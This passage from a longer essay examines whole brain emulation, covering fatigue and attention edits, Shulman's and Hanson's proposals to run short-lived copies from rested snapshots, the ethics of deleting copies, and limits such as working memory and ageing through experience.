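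The averages don't show that participants whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker participants tended to rise above it. The doses were at the high end of medical practice and people took each drug only once, so smaller or more regular doses might work better. The result is also consistent with the drugs' benefits for sustained attention, since watching for a signal doesn't require a clever search. But most of the work anyone would want from an emulation is more like the knapsack task, which does require one, than the clock task.

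An operator might be able to keep the persistence and avoid the disorder if different circuits produce them. The operator could also compare copies from one snapshot to choose a setting that suits that particular person rather than the average volunteer.

### The cost of not looking up

A mind that never drifts from its task would also be slow to notice a fire alarm, or a better idea. How often it should look up depends on what it might miss. Suppose each check costs c minutes of work, important events happen at a rate of λ per minute, and every minute of delay in noticing one costs as much as h minutes of work. With a check every T minutes, the average delay is T/2, so the cost per minute is

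c/T + λ·h·T/2.

The combined loss from checking and delay is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2c/(λ·h)), where c is the time each check takes, λ is the rate at which important events happen, and h is how much a minute of delay matters relative to a minute spent checking. If a check takes half a minute, something important happens once in an eight-hour day and h is 1, the best interval is 22 minutes. If delay matters ten times as much, the best interval is seven minutes.

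For an emulation at 1,000 times human speed, outside events are 1,000 times rarer per subjective minute, and each subjective minute of delay does a thousandth of the harm. The best interval between checks is therefore still 22 minutes of clock time, or about 15 subjective days. A brain that evolved to watch its surroundings at human speed would look up far too often, so a fast emulation could benefit from an edit that makes it less distractible by the outside world. The operator could also have another copy or a simple program handle the alarm.

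That argument does not apply to a person's own thoughts, because they speed up with the rest of the mind. *Mind wandering simultaneously prolongs reactions and promotes creative incubation* describes experiments in which people reacted more slowly when their minds wandered, but those whose minds wandered more solved problems better afterwards. In a further experiment, 22 people took 378 milliseconds to react when off-task and 352 when on-task, and those whose minds wandered more tended to add more items to a plan for the coming week. The samples were small, the planning result could have been chance, and people whose minds wander more may differ in other ways. Still, an operator should be more hesitant to remove mind-wandering from a researcher than from someone watching a gauge.

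### Knowing what to change

Optimists argue that anything that improves attention in a biological brain should work at least as well in an emulated one, and usually better. The operator can give a simulated drug to exactly the right cells, without the liver breaking it down or the drug straining the heart, and can withdraw it instantly. Sotala notes that an emulation could also copy the effects of neurosurgery or genetic engineering. By the time anyone can emulate a human brain, neuroscientists may well know much more about attention than they do now.

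I find the argument about delivery convincing, but the operator still might not know what to deliver. After 75 years of experiments, psychologists still disagree about whether a watcher who misses a signal saw it less clearly, hesitated to report it or was thinking about something else, and each explanation would require a different edit. Sotala himself says that a mind must understand its own architecture to know which changes are sensible, and that emulations may find this harder than minds designed from scratch.

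The drug experiments give a sense of how much is still unknown. Methylphenidate and d-amphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people whose moves held up relatively well on one drug tended to do relatively badly on the other. Standard tests of memory, reaction time and self-control did not predict who would benefit from any of the drugs.

Trial and error on copies could replace some of this knowledge, but not all of it. Even 20 settings, each set to low, normal or high, have about 3.5 billion combinations. A search could try far fewer, but it would need some theory of which settings matter.

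## Working from copies of a rested mind

An operator could avoid fatigue in an emulation, without knowing what causes it or how to edit it out, by starting copies from a snapshot of a rested mind. Most people are rested and attentive for part of the day, and every copy started from a snapshot taken then will begin rested and attentive too.

### Shulman's procedure

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes an operator who regularly saves an emulation's state and finds the state in which it was most productive. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that state, lets it do the task and immediately deletes it, which frees the computer to run a fresh copy for the next task.

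Some jobs take longer to prepare for than the peak state would last. For these, the emulation first learns what it needs to know, and the operator then takes a new snapshot and starts the copies from it. For example, an emulated lawyer might read a case file once, and 50 copies of her could then each check one witness statement.

Shulman thinks working from copies of a rested mind might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. He points out that people's productivity varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and that they do no work while asleep. He cites studies of sleep loss, rest breaks and long hospital shifts, but does not calculate the figure.

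Hanson calls a short-lived copy a "spur". It starts work at the beginning of the day and ends or retires before the day is over. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects them to do most of the work in an economy of emulations, often on tasks that take one subjective hour.

### Where the fatigue rates come from

Hanson chose an hour because of fatigue. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, he writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it by 1 per cent a minute. He concludes that people need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks, taken not much more than an hour or two apart.

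He cites two works for this. *Momentary work recovery* (Trougakos and Hideg, 2009) reviews research and theory on how breaks restore people's psychological resources. It draws partly on Baumeister's work on limited self-control, which large replications have since given little support. The second work, a 2012 paper by Amin Alvanchi and colleagues on working hours in construction, is based on a model from Alvanchi's doctoral thesis.

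The thesis *Incorporating the Effects of Complex Dynamic Interactions* (Alvanchi, 2011) explains both rates. The loss of 0.1 per cent a minute comes from a 2004 laboratory experiment in which people worked for 50 minutes without a break. Their performance fell at about this rate on a task that demanded sustained attention, but did not change significantly on an undemanding one.

Alvanchi calculated the recovery rate from a 1973 rule that people doing mental work need to rest for a tenth as long as they work. If that much rest undoes the loss, recovery has to be ten times as fast as the decline, or 1 per cent a minute. Hanson uses this rate to conclude that breaks should take up about a tenth of the day, which is what Alvanchi assumed in the first place.

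There is also little direct evidence on short rests. Bennett, Gabriel and Calderwood note in *Examining the Interplay of Micro-Break Durations and Activities for Employee Recovery* that most research on recovery from work concerns lunch breaks, evenings and holidays, so less is known about breaks of under ten minutes.

The decline probably does not continue at the same rate all day. At that rate, it would reach 37 per cent after six and a quarter hours without breaks, but accuracy in Wiehler and colleagues' daylong experiment fell by only about five percentage points. The comparison is rough because participants in that experiment could not set their own pace, so we can't tell whether they would have slowed down.

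Even if the rates are right, they imply only a small gain from fresh copies. Someone who starts at full output and works for an hour finishes at 94 per cent and averages 97 per cent. Six minutes' rest then restores the loss, so the average output over the whole 66 minutes is

0.97 × 60/66 = 88 per cent.

A mind that was always at its peak would therefore produce about 13 per cent more. Copies that each worked for an hour would produce only 10 per cent more, because they would skip the break but still tire during the hour. With ten-minute tasks, the gain would be nearly the full 13 per cent. On undemanding work, Alvanchi's model predicts no mental fatigue and so no such gain.

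### Skipping sleep and leisure

Most of Hanson's factor of two or three must come from eliminating time off. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, but their owners have to pay for computing during all 24. Copies that work whenever they are running would therefore double the output for the same amount of computing. Removing fatigue within the working session raises the factor to about 2.3.

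The gain is larger in comparison with people who work less:

| Ordinary working pattern | Gain from copies that always work | Gain if they also stay at their peak |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours every day | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 hours every day | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 40 hours a week | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 hours of intense work every day | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Shulman's "severalfold" gain over an ordinary employee is therefore plausible, but mainly because copies spend no time on sleep or leisure. An emulation that already worked 12 hours a day would gain much less.

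The four-hour figure in the table is based on anecdotes. *How Long Can People Usefully Work?* reports that productive people commonly describe three to five hours a day of deep work on their main priority, plus several hours of less demanding work. Matuschak's *It's hard to do difficult creative work* quotes the psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues, who observed that writers nearly always schedule three or four hours of writing in the morning. If the easier hours are worth half as much as intense ones, someone who does four intense hours and six easier ones gets the equivalent of seven intense hours from the day, and copies that always worked intensely would gain a factor of 3.4 instead of six.

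How much the copies help also depends on why the writer stops at noon. If she stops because she is tired, copies of her morning self could write all day. But if she has run out of ideas and needs the afternoon to find more, the copies would mostly write the same pages.

The mind that supplies the snapshot still has to sleep and take time off. If it takes p hours of computing to prepare a snapshot and n copies then work for h hours each, the share of computing that goes into work is

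n·h / (p + n·h).

The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example of this on Slate Star Codex. One emulation takes a holiday every day, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. With p = 24, the share is 99.9 per cent, yet every copy remembers a life of constant holidays. The shifts should probably be shorter, because lapses built up with time awake beyond about 15.8 hours in the sleep experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe.

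The operator can also use one snapshot indefinitely. In another of Alexander's examples, an emulated surgeon sleeps for one night and the operator takes the snapshot the next morning. Whenever a copy starts to tire, it finishes its current surgery and a rested copy takes over. This would work if nothing the surgeon needed to know changed from one day to the next.

### Choosing the best state

Shulman proposes using the most productive state on record, which could be better than an ordinary rested morning. How much better depends on how much one person's performance varies.

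Some of the variation follows the time of day. Alvanchi's model, which combines published data on the daily cycle with estimates from managers at a steel fabricator, puts output at 73 per cent of the day-shift average at 3 a.m. and 107 per cent at 10 a.m. By these figures, always working at the best hour would yield 7 per cent more than an ordinary day shift. The best hour may differ between tasks. The model has output dipping to 99 per cent at noon, but 2020 research summarised in IZA's *Posts tagged with 'fatigue'* found that performance on cognitive tasks peaked around lunchtime.

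These figures do not measure how much better someone's best days are than their average ones. If daily output followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average, the best of 100 days would typically be about 25 per cent above average. For the best day to be twice as productive as an average one, the standard deviation would have to be about 40 per cent.

A good day is also partly luck, such as an easy set of tasks. If luck accounted for half of the variance in this example, copies from the best day would be only about 12 or 13 per cent better than average. The operator could choose more reliably by starting copies from all 100 snapshots and giving them the same ten test tasks. This would require 1,000 tests, run only once, and would raise the expected gain to about 17 per cent.

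Choosing a good state would therefore probably add much less than skipping sleep and leisure, unless people's best days are far better than their ordinary ones, as they might be in creative work. But if a mathematician had a very good day because she finally saw how to prove a theorem, a snapshot from that morning might not help with the next theorem, and one from that evening would capture her when she was tired.

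### What the copies forget

When a copy ends, whatever it learned is lost unless it leaves notes. Hanson counts this as the main drawback of spurs. Replying to a commenter on the economics site Econlib, he says that workers in many jobs keep learning useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers.

The loss grows if the operator never updates the snapshot. If copies produce 2.3 times as much as a continuing worker, but the worker improves by 20 per cent a year (an invented figure), the worker will overtake them after about four and a half years. The snapshot's knowledge also goes out of date, so an emulated lawyer would need to hear about every ruling made since the snapshot before she could start work.

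The obvious remedy is to let one emulation continue, sleep and learn, and to make new copies from it regularly. Training also costs much less per worker when thousands of copies benefit from it. Shulman suggests teaching many copies in different ways and starting the next round from the best performers. He thinks such improvements could matter more than the gain from working at peak performance.

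However, the continuing emulation learns only from its own work. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. The emulation that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. He therefore expects relying on brief copies of a single central mind to greatly reduce innovation. An operator could keep a continuing emulation for each speciality, but each would need enough work to justify its sleep and leisure.

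Getting to know a task also takes time. If a copy spends half of its one-hour life reading background material, that cancels the doubling gained by skipping sleep and leisure. Shulman's second snapshot avoids repeating the reading, but the mind in it has just spent hours studying. At Alvanchi's rate, three hours of demanding reading would leave that mind 18 per cent below its peak.

The operator could let the emulation recover before saving it. By the same rates, 18 minutes would be enough, though a night's sleep might be safer and could help it remember what it had read. Three hours of reading and eight of sleep make p = 11. With ten one-hour copies, 48 per cent of the computing would go into work, which is no better than one emulation working 12 hours a day. A hundred copies would raise the share to 90 per cent. The method is therefore most efficient when many short tasks need the same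 background.

Long projects are often unsuitable for rested copies because each step depends on what the person understood during the last one. If that understanding is too complex to put into notes, one emulation has to work through the whole project, getting tired and sleeping along the way. By Amdahl's formula, copies that are 2.3 times as productive as a continuing emulation raise total output by about 40 per cent if they can do half the work, and double it if they can do nine tenths. Hanson expects some fast programmers or small teams to spend their whole subjective lives building a single software system.

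### Shared errors, loading and storage

Copies of one snapshot also share its mistakes, and averaging their answers would not remove those mistakes. If the emulated lawyer misread a clause before the operator saved her, all 50 copies would misread the witness statements as a result. A negotiator who faced a new copy each morning could also exploit the copies' similarity by trying a different bluff every day until one worked, then using it on every later copy.

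Storing copies should cost little compared with running the emulation. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, or 288 a day. For a spiking model at 8,000 terabytes per copy, that is 2.3 million terabytes. But on his estimates of computing prices, holding a brain in memory for an hour costs at most a millionth as much as running it at human speed for an hour. Keeping all 288 copies for a year would therefore cost no more than running the emulation at human speed for two and a half hours, and the operator could delete most of them once it was clear which were best.

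Loading snapshots quickly is harder. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour task takes 3.6 seconds of clock time. To load a snapshot in at most a tenth of that time, the machine would have to move about 22,000 terabytes a second. That is 1.2 terabytes a second per node if the machine has as many nodes as the LineShine supercomputer used. Fast memory inside each node could provide this rate, but the machine would need room for a spare copy of the snapshot alongside the running brain.

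### Death or a forgotten hour

Shulman's procedure would end an enormous number of copies, and a copy that wanted to live might spend its hour trying to escape. According to Hanson, emulations would regard the end of a copy after a short task as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death. Shulman credits an early version of this idea to a 1994 article by Hanson. On that view, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking.

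Supporters can appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and continuity (overlapping chains of such links), rather than personal identity. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

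Shulman acknowledges that the survey covers only cases in which a person has a successor. The person who steps out of the machine remembers everything up to the moment of departure. A deleted copy has no such successor, because the sibling copies that share its past have no memory of its last hour.

The drinker's case also differs from the copy's because late at night she can still expect to be the person who wakes up with a headache, even if she will have forgotten why, while the copy's siblings are already living their own lives. Someone who agrees with Hanson could grant that the drinker's brain and body carry on, but reply that if memory is what matters, she is no more closely linked to the person who wakes up than the copy is to its siblings.

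The disagreement is about whether survival requires this particular stream of experience to continue or only that someone similar enough carries on. If similarity is enough, ending a copy after an hour loses very little, while ending it after ten years loses a great deal. If the stream has to continue, the copy dies in both cases. Hanson says it is unclear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies diverge.

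Some people might accept that the copy dies and still agree to be copied. Shulman imagines a soldier willing to die for her country. She might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Alexander thinks the philosophical answer is almost irrelevant to what would happen, because at least some emulations would see deletion as harmless and volunteer for short tasks, and they would outcompete the rest. This is a good reason to expect volunteers, but it does not show that they would be right, since competition would favour those who believed deletion was harmless even if the belief were false.

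### Consent and coercion

In his reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they existed. If the operator takes the snapshot after the person has agreed, every copy starts out agreeing too. He thinks ordinary contracts and property rights would then be enough, without the devotion to a group that Shulman describes. But a copy might feel differently with five minutes left, and a contract it could not leave then would look a lot like coercion.

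The operator could offer to pause reluctant copies instead of deleting them, which would free the processors just as well. Hanson estimates that keeping a paused copy in memory for a century would cost less than running it for an hour, and he expects retirement at very low speed to be cheap. The productivity gain therefore does not require deleting copies, though a copy may see little difference between being deleted and being paused with no intention of restarting it.

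In an Econlib review of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan expects owners to choose people who would not object. He asks why they would not mostly copy humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. A commenter on the review suggests removing self-awareness instead. Hanson replies that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working.

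Caplan also asks why owners would not motivate emulations with threats of pain. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it does not work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit, and that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson separately argues that slavery would bring little profit, because wages would already be close to the cost of running an emulation.

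Low wages would give owners less reason to enslave emulations that were already willing to work, but would not protect someone with valuable skills who refused to make short-lived copies. Threatening such a copy with deletion would be pointless if it was due to end within the hour, and offering it money would be pointless unless it cared about its siblings. An owner determined to use it would therefore have more reason to resort to pain.

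Snapshots would also make abuse easier to repeat and to hide. An owner could try one threat after another on fresh copies until something worked, and no copy would remember the earlier attempts. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft partly because it could lead to torture and slavery. A thief with one stolen snapshot could run as many unwilling copies as the available computers allowed.

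## Limits that remain: working memory, one task at a time, and ageing through experience

A rested copy on fast, reliable hardware would still lose track of a long mental calculation and be unable to follow two conversations at once. These limits seem to come from how the brain is organised, so a faithful emulation would keep them. It might also keep some effects of age, because a lifetime of learning changes the brain even if its tissue never deteriorates.

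### Four items at a time

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in working memory. In 2001 Nelson Cowan estimated the number at about four. An item can be a "chunk", a group of things that someone has learned to treat as one. A chess master may remember a familiar arrangement of five pieces as a single item, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

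The limit on working memory affects reasoning as well as memory for lists. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) point out that working memory capacity correlates strongly with reasoning ability, and that people can reason only about what they can hold in mind together. They compare decay, a limited resource and interference as explanations of the limit.

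According to the decay theory, memories fade within seconds unless people refresh them, for example by silently repeating them. If a memory lasts D seconds and refreshing one item takes s seconds, a person can keep

N = D / s

items alive. An emulation with a speed-up factor of k refreshes each item in s/k seconds, but its memories last only D/k seconds, so N is the same.

Oberauer and colleagues think decay does not cause the limit on working memory, at least for words. If it did, an operator could raise N by speeding up refreshing and leaving decay alone. Long words are harder to remember than short ones, but when experimenters varied complexity and speaking time separately, only complexity mattered. People who typed their answers took about 50 per cent longer than people who spoke them and remembered just as much.

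Decay also fails to explain the limit for pictures. In one experiment, people saw an array of coloured squares for a second and then had to say which of two colours had appeared in a particular place. They did worse as the number of squares increased. The decline was the same whether the question came immediately or a second later, so the limit was present before the memories had time to fade.

The resource theory explains this result easily. If all the items share a fixed resource, each gets less of it when another is added. Some versions of the theory divide the resource continuously, and others divide it into a few slots. Neither explains very well why people remember a list of letters followed by digits better than an equally long list of only letters or only digits. Separate resources for letters and digits would explain this, but the theory would then need another resource for every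 kind of material that showed the same advantage.

According to the interference theory, the brain represents each item as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and patterns that share neurons distort one another. A cue for one item may then bring up its neighbour instead. Mixed lists are easier because letters resemble other letters more than they resemble digits. Oberauer and colleagues conclude that interference fits the evidence best, though the theory has difficulties of its own. Neuroscience News' *Limited Short Term Memory Caused by Interference From Similar Items Seen Earlier* describes a mathematical argument that also supports the theory. According to this argument, interference produces a fixed capacity under very general conditions, while forgetting over time produces one that varies with the timing of the experiment.

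A uniform speed-up would not help under either theory. Running the neurons faster would neither increase the fixed supply nor reduce the overlap among four patterns.

### If slowness harms thinking, why doesn't speed help?

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse argued in 1996 that much of the decline in thinking with age comes from slower processing. He proposed that a slow thinker may run out of time before finishing the steps of a task, or may lose the results of the early steps before finishing the later ones.

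Running an older person's emulation faster would not fully restore their youthful abilities. Extra speed helps the emulation finish a task on time if the deadline comes from the outside world, because it has more subjective time. But it doesn't help the emulation retain an intermediate result until the next step is complete, because speeding up the emulation shortens the result's lifetime and the step's duration by the same factor. Suppose the result lasts two seconds and the next step takes 2.5 seconds. At 1,000 times human speed, the result lasts two milliseconds and the next step takes 2.5 milliseconds, so the emulation still loses the result half a millisecond too early.

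Salthouse's theory is about people whose processing slows down while their memories fade at the usual rate. To reverse that, an operator would have to speed up some processes relative to others, which means editing the emulation. Even then, the second mechanism depends on memories fading, and Oberauer and colleagues list Salthouse's account among the decay theories they consider inadequate. If early results are lost because later work interferes with them, finishing that work sooner may not preserve them.

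### The queue for decisions

When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In the usual explanation, the brain can perceive both signals at once but can choose only one response at a time, so the second choice has to wait. If each choice takes b seconds and the second signal arrives t seconds after the first, the wait is roughly

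delay = b − t,

or zero if t is longer than b. If b is 200 milliseconds and the signals are 50 milliseconds apart, the second response is 150 milliseconds late.

Speed makes a difference here if the signals come from the outside world. At ten times human speed, each choice takes 20 milliseconds, so the emulation finishes the first before the second signal arrives. At 1,000 times human speed, it could keep up with 100 ordinary conversations by recording them and listening to each in turn, and the speakers might think it was following them all at once. If the signals speed up along with the emulation, as they would in a simulated room, the subjective delay stays the same.

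The emulation would also still have only one train of thought. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the example of chess, where even grandmasters consider moves one after another. A player who could examine them all in parallel would have a huge advantage. An operator could give each move to a separate copy, but the copies would then have to explain their conclusions to one another, and none of them would see how a danger in one line resembled an opportunity in another.

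Zheng and Meister suggest that the restriction goes back to the first animals with brains, which needed to steer towards food and away from danger. These animals could be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so they had no use for several plans at once, and human thought may have inherited the same design. This history is plausible, but it does not identify the circuits responsible, which an operator would need to know to remove the restriction.

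### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information human behaviour conveys. They measure it in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

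If the text is a random string of characters, the typist becomes much slower, which suggests that fast typing depends on this predictability.

For memory tasks, the calculation starts from the number of possible arrangements. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders, so knowing the order takes about 226 bits.

| Task | Information | Time | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
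| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

These results come from champions. Some other activities reach higher rates, including speech at 39 bits a second and reading at 28 to 45, so ten bits a second is only a rough figure. It is still tiny compared with what the senses take in. The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

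The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). In a report by The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the argument for conscious tasks but objects that the calculation leaves out the unconscious control of standing and walking. Including it would give a far higher figure, he says.

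There is also evidence that the rate varies. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a moving target, and separated what they could predict from the surprises they had to correct for. People processed surprises at a higher rate when the task was harder. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower figure for deliberate control, only three or four bits a second. The differences between these figures are small compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour, but they make it doubtful that one fixed bottleneck explains them all.

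The figure is also a poor measure of how much thinking goes into an action. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves conveys five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, while someone who picks a move at random within a second conveys at least five bits a second.

At 1,000 times human speed, the typist would produce 10,000 bits per second of clock time, but still ten per subjective second. Reliable neurons would probably not raise the subjective rate. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that noise keeps people slow, because a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, can transmit about as much information as the whole person.

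A direct link between an emulated brain and a computer might not make communication faster. Zheng and Meister predict that people with brain implants will communicate at about ten bits a second however many electrodes they have. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests in Scientific American that neural engineering may never overcome this limit. An operator who could change any connection in an emulated brain would have many more options than a surgeon, but nobody yet knows which connections impose the limit.

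### Biases that come with the design

Sotala distinguishes biases that save computation from biases that rest on false assumptions. For example, someone who has to predict a company's growth over the next five years may save computation by answering the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. The tendency to expect non-human minds to think like human ones rests on a false assumption, and it persists even when experimenters tell people to avoid it.

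There is some indirect support for the idea that more computing power could cure the first kind, since people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along. But a uniform speed-up does not increase the amount of computation in each subjective second, so the easy answer would still come to mind first and feel right. An emulated investor would have more time to question that answer before the market closed, but she would still have to notice that it needed questioning.

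Extra time helps even less with false assumptions, since the investor would keep reasoning from them. Sotala also mentions theories that people evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, such as an exaggerated confidence that attracts allies. In that case, more time could do harm if the investor used it to find better arguments for what she already wanted to believe.

Removing a bias can also make judgment worse. Sotala cites the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, who argue that biased minds sometimes make better inferences. When there are few examples to learn from, a simple rule that ignores most of the evidence can predict better than a complicated one, because the complicated rule fits chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. An operator would need to know when each bias fails before editing it out.

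### Notes, tools and a bigger brain

People already get round the limits of working memory by writing things down. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but with pencil and paper they need to think about only a couple of digits at a time. Working from notes takes more time but less memory, and a fast emulation has plenty of time. Comparing every pair among 20 job candidates takes 190 comparisons. At five seconds each, that is about 16 subjective minutes, or about one second of clock time at 1,000 times human speed.

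Notes work best when a problem divides into small pieces, and help less when the important fact concerns all the pieces at once, such as how 20 parts of a machine will affect one another. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a digital mind intuitively grasp relationships that people now must work out by "plodding calculation". An emulation also has to read its notes, and by the reading figures above, it takes in at most about 45 bits per subjective second, however large its library is.

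An emulated person would still need a calculator. The computer running the emulation may perform 10¹⁸ or more operations a second, but it uses all of them to simulate neurons. The person therefore multiplies no better than before being emulated, just as a living person who knows how neurons work cannot use them as a calculator.

Learning can increase how much working memory holds without any change to the brain's design, because chunks grow with experience. Oberauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first learned pairs of words well. When order did not matter, they could then remember about as many pairs as single words. An emulation with subjective centuries to practise could build very large chunks, but only in the areas it practised.

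To raise the limit for every subject, the operator would probably have to add neurons. Suppose interference is the cause, and the brain superimposes N unrelated patterns on the same n neurons. When the person tries to recall one pattern, the ratio of signal to distortion is about

√(n / (N − 1)).

Going from four items to eight raises N − 1 from three to seven, so keeping the same clarity takes 7/3, or about 2.3, times as many neurons. If each neuron still connects to the same share of the others, the number of connections rises more than fivefold. These figures are only a rough guide because real patterns are related to one another.

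Bostrom says that adding neurons to a cortical area would be easy to try in an emulation. However, the scan contains no values for the new neurons' connections. One safe way to begin would be to duplicate each neuron in the area with all its inputs and outputs, and halve the strength of every outgoing connection. The enlarged area would then behave exactly as before, apart from some averaging of random noise. Any gain would come only later, as the two copies of each neuron learned different things, and nobody knows whether the brain's ordinary learning rules would make the extra neurons useful.

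Sotala observes that brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. He thinks extra parallel computing power might act like extra working memory and let a mind pursue more trains of thought. But a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's, so organisation must matter a great deal too. Hanson assumes in his book that emulations will arrive while brains are still poorly understood, and that nobody will be able to usefully reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks.

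### Growing old without wearing out

As living brains age, they lose connections, their blood vessels stiffen, and damaged proteins build up. An emulation would not undergo these changes unless its equations included them. It would still change with experience, because learning would alter its simulated synapses.

Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, and he expects this to limit an emulation's career. He expects emulations to peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, and to lose out to younger competitors and retire within a few subjective centuries. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 300 subjective years in under four months.

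Nobody has lived long enough to test the figure of a few centuries. Hanson's analogy gives a reason to expect growing inflexibility, but no way to calculate when it becomes a serious handicap. In living people, brain tissue decays as experience accumulates, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

In 2014 the language researcher Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* that experience explains much of what looks like decline. They trained simple computer models on different amounts of text. The models trained on more text recognised words more slowly because they had more to search through and distinguish, although nothing in them had deteriorated. The researchers offered a similar explanation for why older people find it especially hard to learn pairs of unrelated words, such as "obey" and "inch". Long experience of the language has taught them that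 such words do not go together.

A rough calculation suggests that a larger store of knowledge alone would not slow an emulation very much. According to Hick's law, which *Artificial Stupidity* describes, the time needed for a choice rises in proportion to the information in it. For n equally likely options,

time = a + b · log₂ n.

Zheng and Meister give a rate of about five bits a second for laboratory choices, so b is about 0.2 seconds per bit. If recall followed the same law, a person with ten times as much to search would need an extra 3.3 bits, or about 0.7 seconds. That estimate is probably too high, because under the same law finding one word among 30,000 would take three seconds, and people usually take less than one.

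The main objection to Ramscar's account is that older people are also slower at tasks that need very little knowledge, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. If knowledge were the main cause of slowing, people with large vocabularies should also be slower than others of the same age, and they generally are not. Brain scans also show that tissue shrinks with age.

Some of the slowing with age may come from caution. In 2022 Mischa von Krause and colleagues analysed reaction times from more than a million people. They attributed the slowing between the ages of about 20 and 60 mostly to more careful decisions and slower movements, and found a clear drop in the speed of thinking only after about 60. Caution could come from experience, so an emulation might well become more cautious too.

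An emulation would allow a much better test, because researchers could leave out tissue decay, run a person for 300 subjective years and see whether they slowed down or became set in their ways. The emulation would have to be faithful, since one with slightly wrong learning rules might drift in ways that no living brain would.

Inflexibility would also matter less if jobs changed little during a worker's career. A 50-year career at 1,000 times human speed lasts 18 days. Hanson expects the jobs of slower emulations to change before their careers end, because he also expects the economy to double every few weeks. At a million times human speed, 300 subjective years pass in less than three hours, and a worker whose job did not change in that time might never need to adapt.

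Storage could also limit a very long life. Zheng and Meister put an upper bound on the brain's capacity by multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by five bits each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 50 terabytes. (The roadmap's estimate of 8,000 terabytes for a spiking model is the storage a computer needs to run it.) A person who memorised ten bits every second for 100 years, without ever sleeping, would take in less than four gigabytes. At that rate, filling the whole capacity would take 1.6 million years.

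That would be reassuring if the brain stored information efficiently, but it may not. Zheng and Meister suggest that the spare capacity of about four orders of magnitude leaves room for wasteful storage. If each remembered bit takes up 10,000 bits' worth of synapses, the same person would fill the brain in about 160 years. People seem to retain much less than they could take in. One estimate that Bostrom cites puts an adult's memory at about a billion bits, or just over three years' intake at ten bits a second. If most experience leaves no lasting trace, or new memories replace old ones, an emulation might never run out of room. But by the age of 300 it might remember hardly anything from its first century, even if it still knew how to do its job.

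An operator could make an ageing emulation more flexible by letting its synapses change more easily, but new learning would then overwrite old knowledge faster. Extra neurons might reduce this overwriting, if the brain could use them. The surest way to recover the flexibility of a 30-year-old would be to restart a snapshot taken at 30, but the restarted emulation would lack everything learned in the centuries since.
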